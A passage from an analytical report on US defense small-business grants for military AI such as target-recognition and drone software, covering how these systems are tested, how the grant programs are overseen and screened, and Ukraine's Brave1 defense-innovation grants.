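A framework that accompanied President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI addressed this kind of use more directly. It treated real-time identification of people from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action, as a high-impact use that needed extra safeguards. The June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and orders a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days.

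EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's privacy language "lip service". That may be too harsh, since the replacement policy could restore some of the safeguards. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing American law, which doesn't generally prohibit face recognition in public places.

A face match can also become part of a strike. If the network identifies someone entering a building as a wanted commander and an officer orders an attack, the weapon that hits the building will have passed a legal review, but the face recognition program needed none, although an error in it would send the weapon to the wrong person.

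## How the AI is tested along the way

Privacy and weapons rules limit what a system may do, but testing is needed to measure how often it mistakes one face or vehicle for another. During the first two phases of a small business project, the company usually runs the tests itself, sometimes on data it chose. Independent testers tend to get involved only when a military office wants to buy the product.

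### From simulation to a buyer's trial

Each topic has its own tests. HigherGov's *Leveraging Machine Learning for Advanced Passive Sonar Tracking* is a 2026 Navy topic on finding and following underwater contacts by sound. The table compares it with two Air Force topics from the same year, the ones on threat-aware drones and the AC-130J gunship.

| Topic | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
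| Sonar tracking | Algorithms "supported by theory" | Simulation, using recordings from a Navy sonar | No test named |
| Threat-aware drones | Desktop simulation with stand-in aircraft models | Laboratory trial; small-drone flights if money and time allow | Safety analysis and flights on full-size aircraft |
| Gunship search and track | Skipped; company submits documents | Ground tests on sensor feeds; prototype ready for aircrew to try in flight | No test named |

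Phase I does not require anything to work outside a computer. The drone company needs no government data, according to HigherGov, and can build its own model of the aircraft. Simulation is a sensible way to spend $150,000, because it can expose a bad route planner before anyone risks an aircraft. But the company writes both the software and the simulated enemy, so the enemy will tend to behave as the programmers expect.

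For its 2025 Direct to Phase II awards, the Navy SBIR program required each company to submit documents showing that it had done equivalent research and met the topic's technical goals. Government staff then evaluated the documents.

The sonar project has the best data in Phase II because the Navy supplies real recordings. Besides meeting the goals for classification and false alerts, the company must track contacts for at least 10% longer and shrink the area in which a contact might be by at least 15%. These targets are relative to current systems, so their value depends on how good those systems are. If a sonar gives 50 false alerts a day, a 10% cut leaves 45. The topic doesn't specify whether the Navy will hold back some recordings for testing. If the company develops its software on the same recordings used in the final demonstration, the results will look better than they should.

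The drone company could finish Phase II without flying anything. Under the gunship topic, as HigherGov reprints it, special operations aircrew would operate the prototype, which is a good way to find out whether the software reduces their workload. But the topic sets no required detection rate, so the prototype could pass on the crew's favorable impression alone.

In Phase III, the buyer decides what proof to require. In April 2026, an Army office asked companies about software that recognizes explosive hazards for uncrewed vehicles that clear paths through obstacles. It wanted products that at least match the current detection rate without raising the false alarm rate, according to DefenseScoop (2026). To check this, the Army would have to run the old and new systems on the same hazards.

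A military program called Unmanned Systems Autonomy and Interoperability (UxSAI) went further in 2025, when it looked for software to recognize objects at sea. UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025) says that computer vision "rarely performs as intended". The program wanted precision, recall and the F1 score, which averages the two, to be above 85%. It planned to test the finalists' models itself and compare them on missed detections, false alarms and other measures. Any Phase III buyer could copy this approach, although this wasn't an SBIR competition.

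Even this test had weaknesses. The companies had to supply their own testing data as well as training data, and the published criteria don't mention a separate government test set. Precision also depends on how common the objects of interest are in the test. A model that scores 85% on both measures when half the test images show vessels of interest would be right in only about 5% of its alerts at sea if one vessel in 100 were of interest.

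The right balance between missed targets and false alarms depends on what happens after an alert. Navy SBIR's 2026 topic *Active Detection of Low-Observable Surface Targets through Electro-Optical Means* covers spotting periscopes and sea drones. It prioritizes detection and accepts some false alarms, because a camera, recognition software and a human operator then check each alert.

### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

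The Pentagon has detailed guidance on testing AI, only some of which is binding. Its instructions and manuals set requirements, while its guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. The guidebooks include the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a companion on autonomous systems that the Department of Defense (2025) finished that September. Both cover developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still building a system.

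The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the main binding document on operational tests of AI. It requires testers to have a set of test data that the developer never sees. None of the test data may appear in the data used to build the model, and some must differ from it to show how the software performs in unfamiliar conditions. Testers must also examine the consequences of errors and whether users notice when the system behaves unexpectedly.

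The program manager has to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The manager must also decide in advance which changes after fielding will trigger another test.

The manual's rules cover AI-enabled systems on any of the Pentagon's acquisition pathways. They set no minimum cost and are not limited to programs on the operational test office's list. Listed programs also get an outside check. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing in general, the office must agree to changes in a listed program's test and writes its own report on the results. For other programs, the military service's own testers run the test and report to the service. They may do it well, but nobody outside the service has to agree that the test was hard enough.

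Small projects can fall outside the manual's rules and miss an early legal review because a research contract doesn't by itself put a product on an acquisition pathway. The rules probably don't apply until an office starts a program to buy the product or adds it to an existing program. If a base simply orders 20 copies of a finished detector, it's less clear who would count as the program manager.

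How much testing a program gets also depends on its pathway. For urgent purchases, meant to reach troops in less than two years, part of the assessment can come after deployment. On the software pathway, operational testers join the development process "as resources allow". A middle-tier program needs a test strategy before it can formally start.

The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until the Pentagon develops mature ways to test them. This exclusion covers much of the software described earlier, including EpiSci's dogfighting agent and what the Air Force calls "LLM learning" on the gunship, a term whose meaning is unclear. These systems still need an operational test under the general instruction if they join an acquisition program, but the AI manual's requirement for hidden test data doesn't apply to them, though it would be just as useful.

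These rules are Pentagon policy, so the board that Hegseth set up to remove barriers could waive them unless a statute also requires them. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the board meets monthly. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth has described barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

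Congress, by contrast, used the fiscal 2026 defense act to order a team from across the Pentagon to write a common framework with performance standards and testing procedures for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team will disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). A small company's detector may not count as a major system, but it could benefit from shared standards. The Pentagon may struggle to staff this work because its AI oversight office has vacancies.

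### What a clean test proves

Suppose a detector makes no mistakes in its final demonstration. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a given error rate with 95% confidence when that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

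*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 20 clean trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000. A single error raises the required number of trials by more than half.

The last column of the table assumes that a company with the largest ordinary Phase II award, about $2.1 million, spends a tenth of it on these trials.

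| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error | Money available per trial with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 | $7,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | $700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | $70 |

A trial with a real drone needs an aircraft, a crew and a safe place to fly, and $700 covers little of that. If each trial cost $2,000, 3,000 trials would cost $6 million, nearly three times the award. A typical Phase II project can therefore run enough live trials to rule out a very poor detector, but not enough to show that a detector is very reliable.

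Recorded images are much cheaper, and testers can run the software on thousands of them overnight, but the formula requires independent trials. A 100-second video of one truck contains 3,000 frames, and if the software recognizes the truck in the first frame, it will probably recognize it in most of the others, so the video is closer to one trial than to 3,000.

Misses and false alarms also need separate trials. To show that both rates are below 1%, testers need about 300 real targets and 300 harmless objects. Harmless objects are usually easy to find. The gate cameras in the earlier example scan 20,000 people a day, so a base could measure false matches within hours. But 300 examples of a rare missile launcher may not exist anywhere. In an earlier topic on recognizing mines, reprinted by HigherGov, the Navy expected companies to work with reduced data sets.

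The calculation also shows why testers should hide their test data from developers. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a detector, each with a true error rate of 1%. Any one version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. A developer who can keep retrying the same test and report only the best result will probably have an error-free result from a detector that is no better than the rest.

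### When conditions change

The 3/*n* rule holds only for conditions like those in the test. Three hundred desert trials without a failure show very little about how a system will perform in a snowy forest, and more desert trials wouldn't help.

Suppose a detector has a 1% error rate in the conditions its testers covered and a 30% error rate in fog, which they didn't. If a tenth of its real work is in fog, its overall error rate is 3.9%, almost four times the tested rate. An enemy who discovers the weakness will attack in fog whenever possible, so the rate could rise much further. Camouflage, decoys and jamming work the same way, because the enemy chooses them after seeing what the software can do.

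Testing every combination soon takes a large number of trials. Four kinds of terrain and three kinds of light make 12 combinations, and showing an error rate below 1% in each would take 3,600 trials without an error. Testers can sample the combinations, concentrating on those that troops are most likely to meet or where an error would do the most harm. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

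New equipment can have the same effect as new terrain. The Air Force hopes to use its gunship software on many other aircraft, whose cameras may have a different resolution or look down from a different height. Engineers may also have to compress a model to fit it on a small drone's computer, and compression can change the model's answers. The AI manual tells testers to consider this.

A retrained model may recognize new vehicles but get worse at old ones, so the previous version's error-free trials no longer prove much. Training twice on the same data can also produce two different models. Testers can reduce the work of retesting by automatically rerunning every old recording on each new version, and the manual calls for as much automation as possible. This catches mistakes on familiar scenes, but testing the model on new vehicles requires new recordings.

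Generative models make the difficulty worse because they do many tasks and change often. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the traditional approach of testing once and deploying forever is obsolete for these models. They also criticize the Pentagon's aim of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release. If a small company builds its product on such a model, a change of model could invalidate the product's Phase II results even if the company's own code stays the same.

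### When people rely on the software

A test of the software alone leaves out the person who uses it. Suppose a detector gives 200 alerts per shift, about two of them false. After a few weeks, the operator may stop checking carefully. In a demonstration, the same operator knows that evaluators are watching and expects mistakes, so human checking will probably look better than it is in regular use.

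Kane and Chaudhry warn that generative models make this worse because their recommendations are articulate and include exact coordinates. They report that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to help generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds, although many people would have shared the work. Maven isn't a small business project, but an officer using any software that ranks targets would face the same pressure.

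An operator who has seen too many false alarms may ignore a real one. The AI manual requires testers to examine how well people and software work together, including whether users can predict what the system will do. These tests require trained operators and long sessions, which a Phase II budget rarely covers.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that technical scores may not match performance in real operations. A detector with slightly lower recall could be more useful than another if its alerts are easier to check. The only way to find out is to have the people who will use the detector try both.

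### What outside evaluators can see

SBIR data rights let government testers and their support contractors evaluate the software, but a university laboratory with no government contract would usually need the company's permission. Often the bigger obstacle is that the company hasn't delivered everything testers need. They can measure errors with a working copy, but they need the training data and the details of the model to understand why the errors happen or to check that the test images weren't also in the training set. The AI manual tells test organizations to work with the program manager to write this access into contracts, including access to the model's trained parameters. An office can't demand extra rights as a condition of an SBIR award, so it should list the training data as a deliverable from the start and accept the limits on sharing it.

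The most realistic data are often classified, which makes them hard for small companies to get. Work on the Navy's sonar topic will probably become classified in Phase II, so the company must be able to get a secret-level clearance for its facility and staff. A company can't get a facility clearance unless a government office or a cleared contractor sponsors it. Until it has clearance, it has to develop its software on public or simulated data, which may differ from the real recordings.

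Companies also need a government partner to use most military test ranges, where they compete for time with much larger programs. Military experimentation events are one way to get access. The *Fall 2025 Transitions Newsletter* (2025) from Navy STP, the Navy's coaching program for small companies, highlights several SBIR companies that took part in such events that year. These events let a company test in real weather with real users, but usually for only a few days and on a few targets, far short of 300 independent trials.

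CNAS recommends changing range safety rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems because a failed test of an uncrewed aircraft doesn't put a pilot at risk. The change could make trials cheaper, but a failed test could still endanger people on the ground, so the case for it is strongest for small, unarmed drones.

### Cybersecurity and permission to connect

Cybersecurity is the one area where even a tiny project faces a formal standard. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how well a defense contractor protects sensitive government information on its own computers. Level 1 covers basic precautions, and Level 2 covers 110 stricter requirements. The sonar and threat-aware drone topics both call for Level 2. AFWERX told applicants that companies could assess themselves until 10 November 2026. After that, the Pentagon plans to require outside assessors on many Level 2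 contracts.

The product needs a separate approval, called an authorization to operate, before it can run on a military network. To grant it, a designated official reviews the system's security and accepts the remaining risk. This process can hold up a small company that has a finished product and a willing buyer. Hegseth's AI strategy lists these authorizations among the possible blockers. The fiscal 2026 defense act speeds up the process, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology*.

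Neither approval measures the AI's accuracy. A detector could pass every security check and still confuse ambulances with missile launchers. A conventional check might also miss attacks on the model itself, such as a pattern painted on a truck to fool the detector or false examples slipped into the training data. The AI manual includes such attacks in live-fire testing, but few small projects reach that stage.

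Newer rules may narrow this gap. The fiscal 2026 act requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, and the Pentagon must then build it into CMMC and its purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring. The department also issued a manual on cyber developmental testing (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Separate guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

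### What the public can see of the results

No independent test with an error rate appears to be public for any of the small business AI projects described earlier. The available evidence is much weaker, and includes EpiSci's account of its own flight test and the use of Danti's software in an exercise. GAO's October 2026 finding on the responsible AI guidelines is about procedure, not accuracy.

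These systems may still have been tested. The military may have classified the results because they would show an enemy when a detector fails. SBIR data rights probably also keep the government from freely publishing a test report that a company writes under its award. These are good reasons to keep some details secret, but the Pentagon could still say whether an independent test took place, who ran it and roughly how many trials it included.

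Secrecy also affects other buyers inside the government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. A base that has used a drone detector for a year could have records of thousands of alerts, including the false ones. Those records would be better evidence than any Phase II demonstration, and other bases considering the detector should be able to see them.

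## Who oversees the grant programs

The Pentagon's central small business office and several other bodies oversee the grant programs fairly closely, but they look mostly at the companies and their paperwork. The National Academies committee's list of the office's duties does not include collecting users' records of a product's errors.

### The overseers

The Small Business Administration writes the directive that all eleven agencies follow and reports to Congress on the results. Its reports arrive late; as of July 2026, the latest one covered fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service.

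The Pentagon's central office for the grant programs is now called the Office for Small Business Innovation. It publishes the topics, runs the website where companies apply, writes guidance and answers questions from Congress and auditors. The 15 service and agency programs choose the projects. The committee found that some train their program managers thoroughly and others don't train them at all. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the programs, and only the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has joined by choice.

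The 2022 renewal law ordered two series of GAO audits, one on foreign risks and one on open topics. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, investigate suspected fraud, such as a company charging two agencies for the same research. According to GAO, they also help vet applicants or advise on vetting at five civilian agencies. The Air Force uses its own investigators.

In Congress, the small business committees lead on the grant programs, while the armed services committees handle weapons. Several House committees most recently worked together on foreign influence, writing jointly to all eleven agencies in February 2025 to ask about it.

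### How the Pentagon screens for foreign ties

Since 2023, agencies have had to check whether a rival government could get hold of the research by investing in the company, recruiting its staff or hacking its computers. The programs do allow foreign investors to hold a minority stake.

The check starts with a standard form in the proposal, on which the company names any owners or key staff who take part in a recruitment program run by a "foreign country of concern", meaning China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other country that the Secretary of State adds. The company also reports subsidiaries in those countries, investment funds whose leaders have ties there, and technology it has licensed or sold there in the past five years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

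The Air Force reviews every form, then more closely examines proposals that have passed the technical evaluation. Its Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis also reviews foreign ownership and influence for the other Pentagon programs. The checks cover patents, employees' affiliations, debts and investors. A commercial tool also scores the company's cybersecurity using information visible from outside. The office then rates the proposal as low, medium or high risk.

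Some cases go on to counterintelligence officers, who can search classified databases. GAO reports that the Air Force referred 321 proposals to its Office of Special Investigations between March 2023 and June 2025. The Pentagon received about 16,000 proposals in fiscal 2023, so if the Air Force gets roughly half of them, it refers around 2% of those it receives.

The Air Force refused an award to one applicant after finding that the company had filed patents with a university linked to the Chinese government and had not disclosed money from a Chinese venture capital firm. NASA made an award, with extra monitoring, to a company that had disclosed a small investment from a firm partly owned by a Chinese state aerospace corporation. Air Force officials told GAO that they usually refuse awards in such cases because monitoring takes a lot of staff time and a failed safeguard could expose protected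 information.

The 2026 law makes more of these refusals mandatory. An agency must now reject a company that poses a security risk through its connection to anyone on any of eight federal watch lists, including one of Chinese military companies. In STTR projects, the checks also cover the university or other research partner, according to Inside Government Contracts' *SBIR/STTR Is Back and the Department of War Is Wasting No Time* (2026).

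An agency must also reject a company if the main source for the security risk is classified, and it must explain the rejection to the company without revealing secrets. These duties conflict. If an intelligence report confuses an engineer with someone else of the same name, the company might learn only that the problem concerns "personnel", which gives it little to correct. It may apply again in the next round, but the report would still be in the database.

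### How well the screening works, and what it costs

GAO compared each agency's procedures with 12 recommended practices. The Air Force fully followed 11 but did not tell companies to report important changes within 30 days. This omission matters because startups often find new investors after winning an award, and venture capital funds often include foreign money.

GAO examined only the Air Force's program, because it makes the most awards, so the result does not cover the Pentagon's other 14 programs. GAO also checked whether screening procedures existed, which is easier than finding out whether they catch the right companies. It is hard to judge the screening from its 321 referrals without knowing how many were justified and how many risky companies got through.

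Agencies sensibly punish concealment. The Department of Homeland Security refused an award over undisclosed foreign ties, even though the ties themselves posed little danger because the applicant planned to share the research internationally.

Vetting proposals strains small offices the most. The National Academies committee criticizes the Pentagon for screening every proposal when it will fund only a minority of them. High-risk cases are slow and complicated for a small program, which can spend only 3% of its award money on administration. A program with $20 million to award has $600,000 a year for everything from outreach to vetting. The committee recommends concentrating the checks on serious contenders and keeping a central database of companies that have failed them.

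All eleven agencies told GAO that the screening made deadlines harder to meet. But it probably isn't the main cause of the Air Force's delays, because the Air Force's open-topic and conventional awards go through the same screening. In fiscal 2023, according to GAO, the Air Force issued 98% of its open-topic awards within the recommended 180 days but only 36% of its conventional ones. Officials attributed the difference to how the offices handle contracts.

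### The dispute over repeat winners

Some companies win awards year after year. Bresler (2024), in *Testimony of Amanda Bresler*, told a House subcommittee that the top 5% of companies, about 235, received 49% of the Pentagon's Phase I and Phase II money between fiscal 2012 and 2021. The top 25 received 18%, or $2.3 billion. Bresler has a stake in the programs as an executive at a company that has won these awards and sells tools for getting publicly funded technology adopted.

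Critics say that such companies live on research awards and sell little. Bresler notes that one company had projects on ship maintenance, career planning for soldiers, sensors for divers and robotic caregivers, and doubts that any small business can lead in so many fields. Sales data are mixed, as four of the top 25 show.

| Company | Phase I and II awards | Labeled Phase III contracts | Phase III plus other defense procurement and subcontracts |
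|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Optics | $198 million | $297 million | $544 million |
| CFD Research | $103 million | $0.5 million | $53 million |
| Toyon | $92 million | $19 million | $228 million |
| Progeny Systems | $76 million | $875 million | $2,069 million |

Toyon, which has worked on AI for air combat, looks like a poor investment in the third column and a good one in the fourth. The third column leaves out Phase III work that officials failed to label, and the fourth includes contracts that may have nothing to do with the awards. A trade group for small technology companies raised the problem of unlabeled Phase III work with GAO in the industry's defense.

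The National Academies committee concludes that limiting repeat winners could harm the defense industry. It looked at a much smaller group, companies with more than 50 Phase I awards in five years. Only 8 to 19 companies a year met that definition, and they received 13% of the Pentagon's Phase I awards. They were more likely than other companies to win patents, private investment and procurement contracts.

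This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a company with more awards has more chances to succeed. If each award has a 2% chance of leading to a procurement contract, a company with 60 awards has a 70% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98⁶⁰), even if its projects are no better than those of a company with one award. A fair comparison would count contracts per award or per dollar. Bresler made a comparison closer to that and found no consistent relationship between how much a company received and how well it did afterward.

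The committee has one result that avoids this problem. About 60% of the frequent winners' Phase I projects went on to Phase II before fiscal 2019, compared with 45% to 50% for other companies. But a Phase II award is more money from the same program, so it's weak evidence that anyone used the technology.

Both sides also describe the same business model. Bresler suspects that some frequent winners act as middlemen, taking a share of the money to manage the process for independent researchers. The committee found that such companies had an average of 44 lead researchers each, and considers it a benefit that they bring in people who would struggle to apply alone. If the government simplified its applications, the middlemen would have less to offer and this part of the dispute would matter less.

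### Benchmarks and proposal caps

In 2022 Congress set tougher benchmarks for the companies that win the most awards. A company with more than 50 recent Phase I awards must win one Phase II award for every two Phase I awards. A company with more than 50 Phase II awards must average $250,000 in private sales or investment per award, so one with 51 needs $12.75 million. If a company misses its benchmark, agencies limit its new awards for a year.

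Sales to the Pentagon don't count toward the $250,000 benchmark, so a company that sells its target recognition software only to the Army could fail it. The committee wants Congress to count federal money too.

The second remedy is the 2026 law's cap on proposals, which took effect in October 2026. An agency can set the cap by year, call or topic. Zhang (2026), in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*, reports that Senator Ernst's earlier bill would have gone further by limiting each company to $75 million in SBIR awards over its lifetime. By Bresler's figures, about a dozen companies received more than that in Pentagon awards alone over ten years.

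Companies objected strongly to annual caps. Erin Neal, a lobbyist for award winners, said a cap "would be the death of some of these companies" because they usually submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two. That ratio is plausible, since the Pentagon accepted 16% of proposals on open topics and 24% on conventional ones in fiscal 2023.

The Pentagon chose the mildest option, limiting each company to one proposal per topic. That rule already applied to open topics, so the change affects only conventional ones. A company with enough staff could still have applied to all 91 topics the Pentagon announced when the programs restarted. The health department instead set an annual limit for each company in April 2026 and replaced it with a new version in July, according to NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026).

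The per-topic limit should reduce duplicate proposals, but it will do little to reduce concentration. The committee prefers removing company names before reviewers see the proposals, as at least one Pentagon program already does. That prevents favoritism toward familiar companies, though experienced proposal writers would keep their advantage.

### What auditors found in the award data

In September 2025 GAO reported that agencies label their topics inconsistently because the Small Business Administration had never defined "open" and "conventional". At three agencies, more than a third of the conventional topics were as broad as topics that other agencies called open. Congress requires annual comparisons of the two types, which mean little if agencies classify topics differently. The Small Business Administration agreed to write definitions.

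Some award records also lacked the company's identification number, so GAO had to look it up by matching names against a separate registry, which can fail when a company has changed its name. After cleaning the data, GAO counted 3,161 Pentagon awards worth $2.32 billion in fiscal 2023, slightly more than the National Academies committee found in the same government database.

These differences are small, but better totals wouldn't show how many awards paid for software that picks out targets. GAO's staff read 999 topics from across the government for the analysis and scored how narrowly each one defined the problem, the technology and its stage of development. They had no reason to record whether the product might help someone choose targets.

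### Who looks at the military use

The table sorts the overseers' work by subject.

| Overseer | The company | Money and records | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration | Eligibility, benchmarks | Award data, annual reports | None |
| Pentagon's central office | Guidance on foreign risk | Topics, budgets | No review of the whole portfolio among its listed duties |
| The 15 programs | Team, foreign ties | Milestones, spending | One topic or project at a time |
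| GAO | Screening procedures | Award data, delays | Not covered in its audits of the grant programs |
| Inspectors general | Vetting at some agencies | Suspected fraud | Not part of the role GAO describes |
| Congress | Foreign ties, repeat winners | Size of the programs, caps | General rules on weapons and AI |

The people closest to the projects have little reason to look beyond them. Bresler told the subcommittee that program offices are accountable for spending the required amount on eligible companies and getting the promised deliverables, but have no targets for whether the military uses the results.

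The Pentagon steers the portfolio by technology, through its list of critical areas. But the first area on that list is applied AI, which puts maintenance schedulers and target detectors in the same category. Nobody seems to be responsible for counting how many current projects identify people, or how many rely on the same commercial model and would share its mistakes. The Pentagon can ask every applicant the same question when Congress requires it, as it does in foreign-risk screening.

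Adding a similar question about how the software will be used would take little extra work, since all the topics already pass through the central office. The topic's author could state whether the software will find, identify or rank possible targets, and update the answer at Phase II, when fewer projects remain and their purpose is clearer. A public list might show an enemy what the US military lacks, but the Pentagon could give a classified version to the armed services committees.

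## Similar programs in other countries

American agencies are not required to ask every small business applicant whether its software might help someone choose targets. The European Union asks companies a similar question before it signs a defense grant, and Britain expects its defense AI projects to assess their ethical risks during the work. Ukraine pays companies for AI-guided drones while at war, and a front-line unit may be the first outside the company to learn how well a product works.

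### Brave1's grants

Ukraine's government set up Brave1 in 2023 to bring weapons developers, soldiers and officials together. The Innovation Development Fund, a state body, pays its grants. Under the main program a company can receive up to UAH 500,000, 2 million, 4 million or 8 million, depending on its product's technology readiness level. The largest grant is about €160,000 (at roughly 50 hryvnias to the euro), close to what the Pentagon pays for an average feasibility study.

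By September 2026, Ukraine's Brave1 had awarded more than 1,000 grants worth UAH 6.2 billion, or about €124 million, according to *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн*, an article in the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

| Type of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main program | 977 | UAH 2.3 billion | UAH 2.4 million (€47,000) |
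| Special program for missiles and AI | 20 | UAH 145 million | UAH 7.3 million (€145,000) |
| Competitions to build a specified product | 34 | UAH 3.7 billion | UAH 109 million (€2.2 million) |
| EU-funded grants for interceptors and radars | 11 | UAH 81 million | UAH 7.4 million (€147,000) |

The 34 competition projects make up about 3% of the grants and 60% of the money. In these competitions the state sets the technical characteristics and companies build to them, as in an American conventional topic. The subjects include cruise missiles, air defense missiles and autonomy.

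Drone makers hold 215 of the main-program grants, and ground robot makers hold 199. AI is not listed separately and is probably part of many of those drones and robots, so Brave1's AI spending is as hard to total as the Pentagon's.

In the Brave1 competitions, a military commission reviews the applications and the teams present their projects. Independent experts then evaluate the projects separately, and the fund's supervisory board picks the winners, according to Militarnyi's *Eight Companies Secure Brave1 Funding for Ballistic and Air Defense Missile Development*. Proposals on most American topics go through fewer layers of review. But the state auditor found that the board could disregard the scores and refuse a project without giving a reason.

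*Розвиток інновацій та технологій для потреб оборони під час воєнного стану* (2025), an audit report by the Accounting Chamber of Ukraine, covers 2024 and the first half of 2025. It credits the program with funding products that passed official approval and reached combat units, including drones, armed ground robots, acoustic sensors and robotic platforms for use against aerial targets. It also found that the fund had no proper targets for results and no complete system for grant winners to report whether the military used their work. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the fund signed 329 grant contracts before its rules formally stated the program's goals and priorities.

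ArmyInform's *Brave1 grants accelerate technology development for the Security and Defense Sector* (2025) relays a minister's more favorable summary of the same audit. The summary says the program had "proven its effectiveness" and omits the audit's criticisms. The audit supports the narrower claim that some of the products reached the front, but the fund did not collect the information needed to calculate a success rate.

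The fund has since fixed much of this. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's follow-up, *Доповнення до інформаційного повідомлення* (2026), lists seven of the auditor's eight recommendations to the fund as complete. The competition rules now require the board to record why it rejects a top-scoring project. The fund must also monitor projects after the grant ends, which the Pentagon still does poorly. The fund will track whether a product went into production, whether production grew, whether the forces use it, and the jobs and taxes it generated.

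A drone that often misses could do well on all of those measures as long as the army keeps buying it. The fund has also published an outline of how its military experts evaluate proposals. They rate scientific novelty, technical level, and the readiness of the project and its developer, but the outline includes no legal or ethical questions.

### From a grant to the front

Before Ukraine's forces can adopt a new weapon through the ordinary process, the defense ministry has to "codify" it by evaluating it technically and authorizing its supply. Until this year, the military also had to confirm that it needed such a product. A government decision of 2 March ended that requirement, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026), a note by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko.

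The same reform shifted considerable responsibility to manufacturers. A company now approves its own technical specification, and the state registers it. For drones and tactical jamming equipment, a quality certificate from the manufacturer is enough for a purchase, with no further state oversight, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

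Ukraine's Ministry of Defence codified 1,526 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, up from 983 in the same months of 2025 (*Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare*, 2026). Ukrainian drone systems accounted for 565 of them, more than two a day. It's hard to see how anyone could study the recognition software in each one at that pace of approval.

A second route reverses the order of approval and use. Under a government resolution of April 2026, the ministry can buy a small quantity of a new product, codified or not, and give it to chosen units to try in combat. Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), another law firm's summary, sets out the steps:

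1. The ministry collects descriptions of problems at the front and of products that might solve them, including any earlier test results.
2. It buys a limited quantity under a simplified procedure. The company's profit can't exceed 25% of the production cost.
3. The units use the product and report on whether it matches its declared characteristics and helps with the problem. They can attach video, log files or intercepted radio traffic as evidence.
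4. If the report is positive, the ministry can order more and codify the product.

This is quicker than anything in the American system, and it gives the decision to people who depend on the result. Its weakness is that the company chooses which characteristics to declare. If it declares a range and a speed but no rate of false targets, the unit has no particular reason to measure that rate.

Units can also order equipment directly from Brave1 Market, an online catalog. Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military* reported its launch in 2025. By late December 2025, units had ordered UAH 10 billion of equipment, according to Компьютерное Обозрение. That is considerably more than the total of all Brave1 grants.

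Ukraine has little need for an equivalent of Phase III, which lets American agencies buy from a past award winner without a new competition. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Procurement and Development of Weapons and Military Equipment in 2024–2025* (2026) found that more than 90% of the weapons procurement it examined, almost UAH 580 billion out of 614 billion, had no competitive procedure. The audit also found failings in the quality of deliveries and in quality control.

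Companies can still compete without a tender. The ministry counts more than 500 Ukrainian drone manufacturers, and a unit that dislikes one company's drone can order another's. The anti-corruption agency, NACP, supports using combat results to guide purchases. In *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement*, it argues that giving most of the money to drones with demonstrated effectiveness protects against lobbying for particular models.

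### AI guidance and interceptor drones

Brave1's priorities for AI are clearest in a competition that offered a manufacturer up to UAH 100 million (about €2 million) and took applications until 9 September 2025. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions* lists four subjects: autonomous drones, guidance modules and thermal targeting for interceptor drones, AI for stopping guided bombs, and simulators for training and testing autonomous weapons. At the time, more than 200 companies in Brave1 were working on AI.

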